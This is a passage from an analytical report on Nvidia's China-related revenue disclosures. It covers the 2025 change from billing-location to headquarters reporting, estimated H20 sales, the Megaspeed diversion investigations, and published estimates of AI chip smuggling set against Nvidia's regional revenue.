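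Stockpiling would lengthen the delay, because a company that buys chips early because it expects a ban may not have a data centre ready for them. Wear takes chips out of use, but slowly. Epoch thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, so most H20s from 2024 should still work at the end of 2026.

Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters adds a separate timing error. Epoch's constant daily rate assigns about 30% of the April 2025 quarter's H20s to April, because 27 of the quarter's 91 days fell in that month. But Nvidia made all those sales before 9 April. If it sold them evenly over the quarter's 72 days before that date, only 11% belong in April. Epoch's figures imply a total of about 380,000 H20s for the quarter, so on that assumption the constant rate puts roughly 70,000 chips in the second calendar quarter of 2025 instead of the first. The yearly total is unaffected,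 but a reader of the quarterly figures could mistake those chips for deliveries after the ban.

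## The change from billing address to headquarters

In November 2025, Nvidia began sorting the revenue in its geographic table by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the customer's billing location, and it recast earlier periods to match. Outsiders could then compare the same sales sorted both ways. Nvidia's China revenue for fiscal 2025 was $17.1 billion by billing location and $25.0 billion by headquarters, and an estimate of China's H20 purchases that year can start from either figure. Nvidia dropped the Singapore row in the same report, and a year later senators asked whether it had meant to hide that row.

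### What Nvidia changed

Nvidia made the change in its 10-Q for the quarter ending 26 October 2025, which cut the table from five rows to four. In a footnote, it explained that the billing location had often been a customer's central invoicing office, while the products went elsewhere. It believed headquarters gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue".

That is a good reason to stop using billing locations but a weaker reason to use headquarters, which don't show where products went either. Nvidia evidently tracks deliveries, since it had said shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of fiscal 2025 revenue, so it could have published a table by shipping location. Investors might have learned little from such a table if most chips went to server factories in a few countries, whereas a table by headquarters at least shows whose spending Nvidia depends on.

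Nvidia also removed the footnote to the Singapore row, in which it had stated that American customers placed over 99% of the orders for controlled chips billed there. With the new table, it instead attributed 86% of its data centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers that quarter to end customers in the United States and Europe. Its estimate for all of fiscal 2026 was 76%. If data centre products made up a steady share of what Taiwanese customers bought, the figure for the other three quarters was about 71%. Nvidia therefore introduced the estimate in an unusually favourable quarter. The July 2026 table has no such estimate.

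### The same sales on two bases

The table below gives revenue in billions of dollars, first by billing location and then by headquarters. The headquarters figures for the April 2025 quarter are the half-year figures Nvidia reported in August 2026 minus those for the July 2025 quarter. For the July 2025 quarter, the split between Taiwan and "Other" by billing location is estimated from the running totals in *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography*, a page on the financial data site Stock Analysis.

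| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 27.0 → 31.5 | 61.3 → 77.5 | 20.7 → 25.7 | 23.5 → 32.9 |
| Taiwan | 13.4 → 14.9 | 20.6 → 23.6 | 7.2 → 7.6 | 8.5 → 8.9 |
| China (including Hong Kong) | 10.3 → 12.3 | 17.1 → 25.0 | 5.5 → 9.7 | 2.8 → 4.0 |
| Singapore and "Other" | 10.2 → 2.1 | 31.6 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 1.1 | 12.0 → 1.0 |

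The change moved $27.2 billion of fiscal 2025 revenue, about a fifth of Nvidia's total, out of Singapore and "Other". The United States gained $16.2 billion, China $7.9 billion and Taiwan $3.0 billion.

China revenue also grew faster when measured by headquarters. It doubled in fiscal 2025, the first full year after the October 2023 export rules, compared with a 66% rise by billing location. Some of the additional purchases may have gone to data centres outside China, so the faster growth is better evidence about what Chinese companies bought than about what entered the country.

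In the April quarter of fiscal 2026, the change added $4.9 billion to the revenue figure for the United States and $4.1 billion to the figure for China. In the July quarter, it added $9.4 billion to the United States figure, nearly as much as the $10.2 billion that Nvidia had billed to Singapore, and only $1.2 billion to the China figure.

### H20 sales billed outside China

H20 sales are the most obvious explanation for the difference between the quarters. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the April quarter, before the licence requirement, and none to customers based in China in the July quarter. If Chinese companies had been buying H20s through offices in Singapore, the recast would have moved those sales to the China row, and the amount moved would have fallen when the sales stopped.

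The nine-month figures that Nvidia recast in November 2025 make it possible to follow the gap between the two China figures over a longer period:

| Period | China by billing location | China by headquarters | Gap | Gap as a share of the headquarters figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2024 | $10.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $2.0 billion | 16% |
| First half of fiscal 2025 | $6.2 billion | $9.1 billion | $2.9 billion | 32% |
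| Quarter to October 2024 | $5.4 billion | $8.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 33% |
| Quarter to January 2025 | $5.5 billion | $7.8 billion | $2.3 billion | 29% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $5.5 billion | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 43% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $2.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.2 billion | 31% |

Changes in the gap fit the timeline of the H20 well. The gap averaged $0.5 billion a quarter in fiscal 2024 and about $1.5 billion a quarter in the first half of fiscal 2025, when the chip was new. The gap peaked in the last quarter before the licence requirement and then fell by $2.9 billion.

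But H20s cannot be the whole explanation. In the July quarter, Chinese companies still made 31% of their purchases through addresses outside China, and none of those purchases were H20s. They could have been gaming cards, networking equipment or weaker data centre chips. The fiscal 2024 gap also opened before Nvidia was selling H20s in volume. It may include A800s and H800s, which Chinese companies could lawfully buy until October 2023.

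The drops between the April and July quarters give a rough range for the H20s that Nvidia billed outside China. The drop in revenue billed to China suggests about $1.9 billion, as explained in the section on Singapore, and the drop in the gap suggests an upper limit of $2.9 billion. Both figures assume that Chinese companies' other purchases did not grow between the two quarters. The two drops total $5.7 billion, more than the $4.6 billion of H20s sold, so purchases of other products must have fallen by at least $1.1 billion.

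That range implies that Nvidia billed 40–65% of its H20s outside China in the April quarter. Applying the same share to the $12.0–14.2 billion of H20 revenue estimated for fiscal 2025 gives roughly $5–9 billion, which would cover most or all of that year's $7.9 billion gap. A more cautious calculation takes the July quarter's figure of $1.2 billion for other products that Chinese companies bought through foreign addresses and applies it to every quarter of fiscal 2025. That leaves only about $3.1 billion of the gap for H20s, which is probably too low because those other purchases were presumably smaller a year earlier. H20s most likely explain more than half of the gap.

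The 99% statement is compatible with this because it covered only controlled chips and almost certainly left out the H20. The recast figures loosely support this reading. If nearly everything billed to Singapore in the April quarter had been controlled chips for American customers, the United States should have gained close to $9.0 billion. It gained $4.9 billion, so about $4 billion could have been other purchases in Singapore. In the July quarter, the same subtraction leaves only $0.7 billion.

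For this account to hold, American purchases billed to Singapore would have had to nearly double in three months. Nvidia's disclosures about its largest customers make that less surprising. A buyer it called Customer A accounted for 16% of revenue in the April quarter and 23% in the July quarter, an increase from about $7.0 billion to $10.8 billion. The July amount is larger than every row of the recast table except the United States, so Customer A must have its headquarters there. Nvidia did not disclose where it sent Customer A's invoices, but this one American company's purchases grew by nearly $4 billion just as the H20 sales ended.

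### Why the recast cannot prove a route

Each change in a row is a net movement: the sales that entered the row minus those that left. Nvidia published the totals before and after, but not how much moved from one row to another. Quite different sets of movements can produce the same totals, as these two invented patterns for the April 2025 quarter show:

| Movement | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
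| Singapore to United States | $4.9 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Singapore to China | $4.1 billion | – |
| United States to Taiwan | – | $4.1 billion |
| Taiwan to China | – | $4.1 billion |

In both patterns, about $0.5 billion also moves from "Other" to Taiwan and a little to China. Both then reproduce the recast table.

In the first pattern, Chinese companies bought $4.1 billion of products through Singapore. In the second, American customers placed every order billed to Singapore, so Chinese companies bought nothing there. They instead placed $4.1 billion of orders through offices in Taiwan, and Taiwanese server makers placed the same amount through offices in the United States.

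The first pattern, in which Chinese internet companies used subsidiaries in Singapore, is much more plausible. Taiwanese server makers do have American offices, but the second pattern also requires Chinese companies to account for more than half of the $7.2 billion billed to Taiwan. A mixture is also possible, and the published figures do not show the proportions.

The gap between the two China figures also excludes any H20s that Chinese companies bought through Taiwanese server makers, because the headquarters table lists those sales under Taiwan.

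A table with billing locations down the side and headquarters across the top would show how much revenue moved from Singapore to China. Nvidia must have had most of the information for such a table when it recast the figures. The Senate Finance Committee letter includes a similar request, for a list of every customer behind the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025, with the revenue from each.

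### The dispute over the motive

Critics connect the change to Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the senators' letter, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Nvidia's August quarterly report still had a Singapore row, but the next one, in November, did not.

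In their letter, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren wrote that this timing raised questions about whether Nvidia wanted to hide the extent of its ties to Megaspeed from investors. They gave Nvidia until 14 December 2026 to explain whether sales to Megaspeed or other Singapore entities had influenced the decision. They also cited a New York Times report that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he knew of discussions with the SEC but not the details, according to EconoTimes.

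Rogelberg, reporting for Fortune, asked Nvidia whether the change had anything to do with blocking Megaspeed, but the company did not respond. She quoted Shiva Rajgopal, a professor of accounting and auditing at Columbia Business School, who found the timing curious but warned that nobody could tell from public information alone whether concerns about Megaspeed had caused the change.

Huang rejected the accusation at the hearing. When Senator Angela Alsobrooks cited Singapore's 22% share of revenue and asked about the figure's disappearance, he told her that Nvidia had changed the disclosure "to address precisely your misunderstanding", IANS reported. He also denied that the company had been dishonest to shareholders.

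Huang's explanation has some support, because since 2023 people had been reading Singapore's billed revenue as a measure of chips sent there, despite Nvidia's footnotes. But his account differs from the one in the filing. Nvidia wrote that headquarters better represented where its revenue came from, while Huang told senators that the new basis helped shareholders see where chips were going, which it does not do. Rogelberg pointed out that the earlier reports had explained Singapore's role in invoicing. Nvidia could have kept that explanation and published the headquarters table beside the billing table.

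The timing of the reports is weaker evidence of concealment than the critics suggest. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, dated the change to June 2025, the month Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. But about two months after the block, Nvidia published its largest Singapore figure, $10.2 billion. A company trying to hide its Singapore business would have had reason to make the change before that report. But preparing a new table takes time, so the delay does not rule out a connection between the block and the change.

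The simplest explanation is that Nvidia wanted to drop a row of its revenue table that drew hostile questions every quarter. It could have wanted this without hiding anything about Megaspeed in particular. The case for a link to Megaspeed would be much weaker if internal records showed that Nvidia's finance staff were already working on the change before the Commerce Department's request in May 2025, and stronger if they showed that the idea first came up in the weeks after the block.

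Official investigations of Megaspeed have not led to charges, and the company denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* (2026).

Whatever the motive, the change removed useful information. Nobody outside Nvidia can see whether revenue billed to Singapore fell in the quarters after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Whether a fall would have meant anything depends on where Nvidia billed Megaspeed's purchases (see "Megaspeed: one Singapore customer and the regional totals"). At the hearing, Scott asked for a complete accounting of revenue from Singapore, Malaysia and other South-East Asian countries and of the chips sold or shipped there, and Huang agreed to provide it.

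### Errors from joining the two series

Comparing the new headquarters-based figures with the old billing-address figures shows changes that never happened. Nvidia's China revenue for the October 2025 quarter was $3.0 billion by headquarters, which appears to be a 7% rise from the $2.8 billion by billing address in the previous report. On the headquarters basis, it fell by 25%, from $4.0 billion.

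The history on Stock Analysis contains a larger error of this kind. It gives China revenue as a running total for the previous 12 months. The total for October 2025 is $16.8 billion, which matches the sum of three quarters by billing location and one by headquarters. Using headquarters throughout gives $24.4 billion. The next total, for January 2026, is $19.7 billion and uses only headquarters figures. The site therefore shows China revenue rising by 17% when it fell by about a fifth.

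The site's United States column shows $66.2 billion for the quarter ending in January 2026. The site got this figure by subtracting the three earlier quarters from Nvidia's annual total, but the total is by headquarters and two of those quarters are still by billing location. The figure would mean that American customers supplied 97% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. Using headquarters for all the quarters gives $51.9 billion, or 76%.

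Percentages can mislead in the same way. EconoTimes compared the 50% of revenue that Nvidia attributed to customers outside the United States in its July 2025 report with the 31% in its October report. The whole drop comes from the new method, since the share rose from 30% to 31% when both figures are based on headquarters.

Any comparison that crosses July 2025 is safest using only recast figures, which go back to fiscal 2024. For earlier years, Nvidia has published regional revenue only by billing location, so no consistent series covers the whole period of export controls on AI chips.

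### The Singapore subsidiary's accounts

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported on a different and much larger Singapore figure, from the annual accounts of Nvidia's subsidiary there, NVIDIA Singapore Pte Ltd. According to the extract on Slashdot, the subsidiary had revenue of $117.8 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. Sales to another Nvidia company made up $13.6 billion of that, leaving about $104 billion from outside customers, the figure in the headlines.

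The article described the $23.7 billion in Nvidia's fiscal 2025 table as revenue that "the Singapore office generated", which confuses the buyer with the seller. The old Singapore row showed revenue invoiced to Singapore addresses by any Nvidia company. The Singapore subsidiary's accounts include all its own sales, including those to customers in other countries.

NVIDIA Singapore's revenue and the old Singapore row, which was based on billing address, can each include sales that the other leaves out. If a server maker based in Taipei buys chips from NVIDIA Singapore and is billed in Taiwan, the sale counts towards the subsidiary's revenue, but the geographic table lists it under Taiwan whether it uses billing address or headquarters. If a different Nvidia company sells chips to an American cloud company and bills its Singapore office, the sale counts in the old Singapore row but not in the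 subsidiary's revenue.

The two measures were far apart in the previous year's accounts. The $104 billion was 72% more than the year before, which implies outside revenue of about $61 billion in fiscal 2025. Nvidia billed only $23.7 billion to Singapore addresses that year. Even if the subsidiary made all of those sales, it must have billed about $37 billion more to addresses elsewhere.

The subsidiary's revenue grew 72%, while Nvidia's total revenue rose 65% in the same year, so the subsidiary's share of the total rose only from about 46% to 48%. The accounts therefore do not suggest that Nvidia moved a large amount of new business into Singapore after dropping the row.

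Nvidia's table of revenue by customer headquarters shows that customers based outside the United States, including those in China, bought $66.3 billion of its products in fiscal 2026. The subsidiary's outside sales were $104 billion, so at least $38 billion must have come from customers with American headquarters. Direct customers with Chinese headquarters bought $19.7 billion from all of Nvidia, so they accounted for at most 19% of the subsidiary's outside sales. Both limits assume that the Singapore accounts and Nvidia's SEC filings record sales at about the same time and value.

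These results fit the Financial Times' description of the subsidiary as a global sales hub that few chips physically pass through, but they do not show who used the chips.

The subsidiary made a profit of $53 million, less than 0.05% of its revenue. It probably buys its products from other Nvidia companies for almost as much as it charges customers, which leaves most of the profit with those companies. The Financial Times took the small profit as a sign that Nvidia could gain little from Singapore's low corporate tax rates.

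Tax reports could provide another regional breakdown. Large American multinationals give the Internal Revenue Service a country-by-country report of their revenue, profit and tax. The Senate Finance Committee letter asked whether Nvidia's tax filings showed that revenue from some Singapore sales came from elsewhere, including China. If Nvidia's report assigns each sale to the country of the Nvidia company that made it, the Singapore figure for fiscal 2026 would be close to $117.8 billion. That figure would reflect Nvidia's corporate structure and would be no better than the other figures as a measure of chips sent to China.

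### Which basis suits which question

| Question | Better basis | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much do Chinese companies buy directly from Nvidia, including for use abroad? | Headquarters | Leaves out purchases through Taiwanese or American server makers |
| How much do customers buy through offices in China? | Billing location | Leaves out orders by Chinese companies' foreign offices |
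| How much do Chinese companies buy through foreign offices? | The difference between the two | Shows only net movements, and ends in July 2025 |
| Are customers moving their invoicing from one country to another? | Billing location | A new invoice address need not change where the chips go |
| How many chips enter China? | Neither | Requires shipping records and information about resale |

Revenue by customer headquarters is the better starting point for most questions about Chinese demand, because the billing figures left out nearly a third of what Chinese companies bought directly in fiscal 2025. The newer headquarters figures are also closer to the export rules that depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

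Billing locations were more useful than headquarters for noticing unusual buying patterns in third countries. The headquarters table combines every country except the United States, Taiwan and China in a single row, which came to only $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026. A new buyer in Malaysia or Singapore could spend a billion dollars with Nvidia, and the table would not show which country it was in.

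## Megaspeed: one Singapore customer and the regional totals

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China, rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports up to 2025. Journalists have obtained Megaspeed's customs data, contracts and accounts, so its purchases offer a test of how large a flow of chips must be to be noticeable in Nvidia's regional revenue.

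### The accounts

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its Singapore filings list assets of $33 million for 2023 and $3 billion for 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Revenue rose from zero to $294 million, and the company lost $20 million after tax.

The $3 billion is a poor measure of how many chips Megaspeed owned, because assets also include cash, unpaid bills from customers and advance payments to suppliers. According to the same filings, Megaspeed spent only $844,555 on investing activities in 2024. Companies normally record cash payments for equipment there, so Megaspeed must have acquired most of its assets in some other way. It may, for example, have bought servers on credit or recorded them as inventory.

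### What the $13.3 billion covers

In December 2026, Reuters described 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. AsiaOne carried the main report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer for computing power, and Aivres Systems, a California server maker, appears repeatedly as a supplier. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023.

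The $13.3 billion includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*), so it is not a total of chip purchases. The table below groups the largest entries in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

| Type of entry | Amount listed | Would it bring Nvidia revenue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
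| Servers and parts from Aivres | $2.5 billion | Yes, when Aivres bought the chips |
| Two refundable deposits from Apex | $3.6 billion | No |
| Agreements to supply computing power, apparently to Apex | $1.9 billion | No |
| Data centre space in Malaysia | $1.9 billion | No |
| Deals between Megaspeed's own companies | $0.3 billion | No |

Only the $2.5 billion of Aivres orders would have led to sales by Nvidia, and part of that money paid for Aivres's own work and other components. The same hardware may also appear in more than one entry. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres for $547 million, and a $445 million computing agreement listed under Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules". Because the quantities match, Megaspeed appears to have bought the servers and rented them to Apex.

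The Aivres orders include 6,516 servers with H100 or H200 chips, at about $244,000 each. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about 52,000 chips. Speedmatrix also ordered 249 newer GB300 modules for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these are probably full racks of 72 GPUs, which would add about 18,000 chips, for a total of about 70,000. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers filled.

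Apex's two deposits work out to about $3.4 million per system, slightly more than Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 module. If the systems were similar, Apex was in effect financing the hardware in advance.

### Where the hardware went

Trade records give a better idea of what arrived. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products that Megaspeed bought through its Malaysian subsidiary, mostly from the US branch of a sanctioned Chinese company. Megaspeed installed chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, in data centres that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. It also planned to install 85 racks of GB200 servers in Bangkok in April 2025.

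Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, more than half of them Blackwell-generation, according to Thairath Online. The count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The gap of 50,000 chips is the main public evidence that Megaspeed may have diverted hardware, but it has other possible explanations. Some of the chips could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, or another company in the region could have bought them. Megaspeed could also have imported some after Nvidia's count. Investigators could settle the question by matching the serial numbers of the imported chips to those of the installed ones.

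The internal records do not show hardware reaching China either, and they do not name the final users of the computing power.

### Megaspeed in the geographic table

Nvidia and Aivres both supplied Megaspeed, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The region to which Nvidia assigned a sale therefore depends on who bought the chips from Nvidia.

| Transaction | By billing location | By headquarters |
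| --- | --- | --- |
| Aivres buys chips and sells servers to Speedmatrix | United States, if Nvidia bills Aivres in California | United States, or China if Nvidia treats Inspur as the parent |
| Megaspeed buys from Nvidia and is billed in Singapore | Singapore | "Other" |
| Speedmatrix buys from Nvidia and is billed in Malaysia | "Other" | "Other" |
| Apex rents computing power from Megaspeed | None | None |

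The first line probably describes most of what Megaspeed bought. Those chips ended up in Malaysia or Indonesia, but neither version of the table would have linked the revenue to South-East Asia. If Nvidia counted Aivres as Chinese, the sales would have increased the total in the China row, even though the chips didn't go to China.

Apex's payments went to Megaspeed, so they never appeared in Nvidia's accounts. Alibaba's spending on this computing power is therefore missing from the China row, even on the headquarters basis. Reuters had reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in South-East Asia. For comparison, Nvidia's China revenue for fiscal 2026 was $19.7 billion.

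Nvidia's 99% statement limits how much Megaspeed could have added to the Singapore row in 2025. The statement leaves $192 million for customers based outside the United States in the half-year to July, so Megaspeed could have bought at most that amount of controlled chips directly, unless Nvidia billed the purchases somewhere other than Singapore. Orders from Aivres, which is based in California, could count towards the 99% even when the servers were for Megaspeed.

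The Singapore row would probably have revealed little about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, which weakens the suspicion that Nvidia dropped the row to hide them. If the 99% statement is accurate, ending direct sales to Megaspeed would have removed less than $192 million from the row's half-year total of $19.2 billion, and readers could not have noticed a change of 1%. The row would have been little more useful for 2024, which the statement does not cover, because it normally fluctuated so much.

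### Renting chips abroad and moving them to China

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without anyone moving them to China. It can rent servers in Malaysia, for example, and send data and receive results over the internet. US rules generally allowed this during the period the Megaspeed records cover, but a November 2026 rule now requires licences for some foreign data centres (see "Licensed H200 sales and the China row in fiscal 2027").

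The Apex agreements provided for computing power from data centres outside China, so they are evidence of this kind of remote use, but they do not show that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

The legal line between remote use and diversion is less clear when the Chinese customer pays for the hardware. The New York Times noted that serving Chinese customers remotely is not necessarily illegal, but that it can be unlawful if a company acquires the chips on behalf of a Chinese company. Apex's large deposits are a reason to investigate whether that happened here, but they do not prove it, because a cloud company may also ask for a deposit before it buys expensive equipment for a long contract.

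Counts of smuggled chips leave out remote use, so they understate how much computing power Chinese companies can use. Adding the Apex contracts to such a count would mix rented capacity with chips in China.

### The investigations and the denials

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025, the month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company on site to check how it was using its chips. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments gave this account in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

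A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state in the rule that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba disputed the listing and denied that Apex had ever diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

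Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Times of India. In November 2026, Nvidia said the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

The joint statement is a reason to doubt that the matter was settled in 2025. If the June inspection had cleared Megaspeed, the Justice Department probably would not have taken up a criminal investigation afterwards. But an open investigation does not prove diversion, and prosecutors may have evidence for or against it.

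In its December reply to Reuters, Nvidia no longer called the claims debunked. It said it was cooperating with congressional investigations and that its policy was to comply with export controls. It also said it was still checking Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police instead investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. (She is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.) The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. The police finding therefore does not clear Megaspeed or show whether any chips went to China.

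### The separate fraud case in Singapore

In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case unrelated to Megaspeed. Prosecutors accused them of misrepresenting where servers containing Nvidia chips would end up, in transactions worth $390 million. The servers had gone to Malaysia. By November 2026, Singapore had charged four people and was still investigating.

Epoch AI lists two cases, worth $250 million and $140 million, that appear to be parts of this one, since they add up to the prosecutors' total. It estimates that they involved about 15,600 H100s, or $25,000 a chip. Even if Nvidia had billed the full $390 million to Singapore, that would be only 1.6% of the $23.7 billion it reported for Singapore in fiscal 2025. The true share must be smaller, because the $390 million is the price of finished servers.

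### Estimates of smuggled chips

The best-known estimate for 2024 is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China, with a median of about 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Their model simulates two channels:

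- Sellers in China: 38 to 150 vendors, each handling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.
- Cloud companies in South and South-East Asia acting as fronts: one to ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40–99% of them.

Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first channel on a large scale, and a 20% chance that they used both. The remaining 5% allowed for the whole framework being wrong. The median therefore depends mainly on how many sellers journalists and researchers found and on the order sizes those sellers described. Some sellers may have exaggerated or had no chips, and others may have avoided attention.

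Epoch AI estimated that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (range 66,000–440,000) and 280,000 in 2025 (range 110,000–751,000). Its 2024 estimate is similar to CNAS's, but the two are only partly independent because Epoch reused CNAS's assumptions about vendors. Epoch also used a list of alleged diversions, which it adjusted for undetected cases. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of diversion is detected.

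Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, or 39% of the total for all alleged diversions. Because it is uncertain how many of them Megaspeed diverted, Epoch varied the number from zero to 50,000 in its simulations. It estimated that all smuggling through 2025 came to 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

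Researchers can document far fewer shipments individually. C4ADS found 50 in trade records from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, and considers this almost certainly an understatement. Smugglers can misdeclare goods, so the small total is weak evidence against the larger estimates.

### How large a flow would stand out

Comparing CNAS's estimate with Nvidia's revenue requires the price Nvidia received, not the Chinese black-market price. One reported order of 2,400 H100s cost the Chinese buyer $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, but that included the servers and the smugglers' profit. The table uses $25,000, Epoch AI's average price for a Hopper chip outside China. This is probably somewhat high for 2024, since about a third of the chips in CNAS's estimate were older A100s. The high case uses 800,000 chips, which Epoch reports as the top of CNAS's 90% range.

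| | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 | 140,000 | 800,000 |
| Revenue for Nvidia at $25,000 each | $0.25 billion | $3.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Share of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue ($130.5 billion) | 0.2% | 2.7% | 15% |
| Size relative to the Singapore row ($23.7 billion) | 1% | 15% | 84% |
| Average per quarter | $0.06 billion | $0.9 billion | $5.0 billion |

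Smuggling at the median level would not be visible in Nvidia's total revenue. The total grew by $3.9–5.0 billion in every quarter of fiscal 2025, so a year of such smuggling was worth less than one quarter's normal growth. When Nvidia was short of chips, smuggling may not have changed the total, since other customers would have bought the same chips.

The Singapore row is smaller, so it is a more sensitive test, but it also varied a lot. Between January 2024 and July 2025 it changed by an average of $1.3 billion a quarter, with a standard deviation of $1.4 billion. By a common rule of thumb, a change is unusual if it is more than two standard deviations from the average, so a new flow would have to add about $2.8 billion to the row in a single quarter to stand out.

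At $25,000 each, $2.8 billion buys about 113,000 chips a quarter, or 450,000 a year, which is more than three times CNAS's median. This threshold is rough because it rests on only six quarterly changes. It also assumes that Nvidia billed every smuggled chip to Singapore and that the flow began all at once, and it would be higher otherwise. A flow that took a year to reach the median rate would have added only about $0.2 billion to each quarter's change.

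Megaspeed's purchases would have stayed below the threshold even if it had bought all $4.6 billion of its hardware directly from Nvidia, been billed in Singapore and made half of those purchases in one quarter. That would have added $2.3 billion to Singapore's revenue for that quarter. The 50,000 unaccounted-for chips totaled about $1.7 billion over the whole period.

A jump above the threshold would still not show what caused it. Singapore's 18% is a share of Nvidia's billed revenue, not of its shipments, but Grunewald and Fist described it as exports to Singapore and treated it as a sign of diversion, arguing that the region could hardly need so many chips. Their estimate of 140,000 chips does not depend on this argument, because they based it on reports about sellers and orders.

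Regional totals are more useful for setting upper limits. In fiscal 2026, all direct customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China, including those in Europe and Japan, bought only $4.3 billion of Nvidia products. Epoch's median estimate for 2025, 280,000 chips, would have cost at least $7.0 billion at $25,000 each. If that estimate is right, front companies based in South-East Asia cannot have bought all those chips directly from Nvidia. At least $2.7 billion worth must have passed through direct customers based in the United States, Taiwan or China, such as server makers. Those customers' far larger legitimate purchases appear in the same rows.

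## Licensed H200 sales and the China row in fiscal 2027

In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China was $7.88 billion, up from $4.55 billion a quarter earlier and about $3 billion in each of the two quarters before that. Little of the rise came from AI chips for Chinese data centres. In the same report, Nvidia said shipments of data centre Hopper products to China were less than 1% of data centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. At least about $7 billion of the China row therefore came from other sales.

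### What the other $7 billion could be

Gaming and workstation cards are the most obvious source of this revenue, because Nvidia could still ship many of them to China without a licence, but they cannot plausibly account for all of it. Chinese customers would have had to buy 97% of everything Nvidia sold worldwide outside data centres that quarter, which came to $7.2 billion.

The same quarter of 2025 gives a more realistic share. The China row was $4.0 billion by headquarters and included no H20 sales. Kress's remarks implied that $0.4–1.2 billion of it came from data centre products. The other $2.8–3.6 billion was 49–63% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres. That share is high partly because Chinese computer makers such as Lenovo buy graphics chips for machines they sell worldwide. At the same share, the China row for the July 2026 quarter would include $3.5–4.6 billion of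 revenue from outside data centres.

| Part of the China row, quarter to July 2026 | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Hopper data centre products | Under $0.9 billion |
| Gaming, workstation and car products | $3.5–4.6 billion |
| Everything else | $2.4–4.4 billion |

If the last line is wrong, it is probably too low. Kress may have counted only data centre sales into China. If so, Chinese companies' purchases for other countries inflate the share in the middle line.

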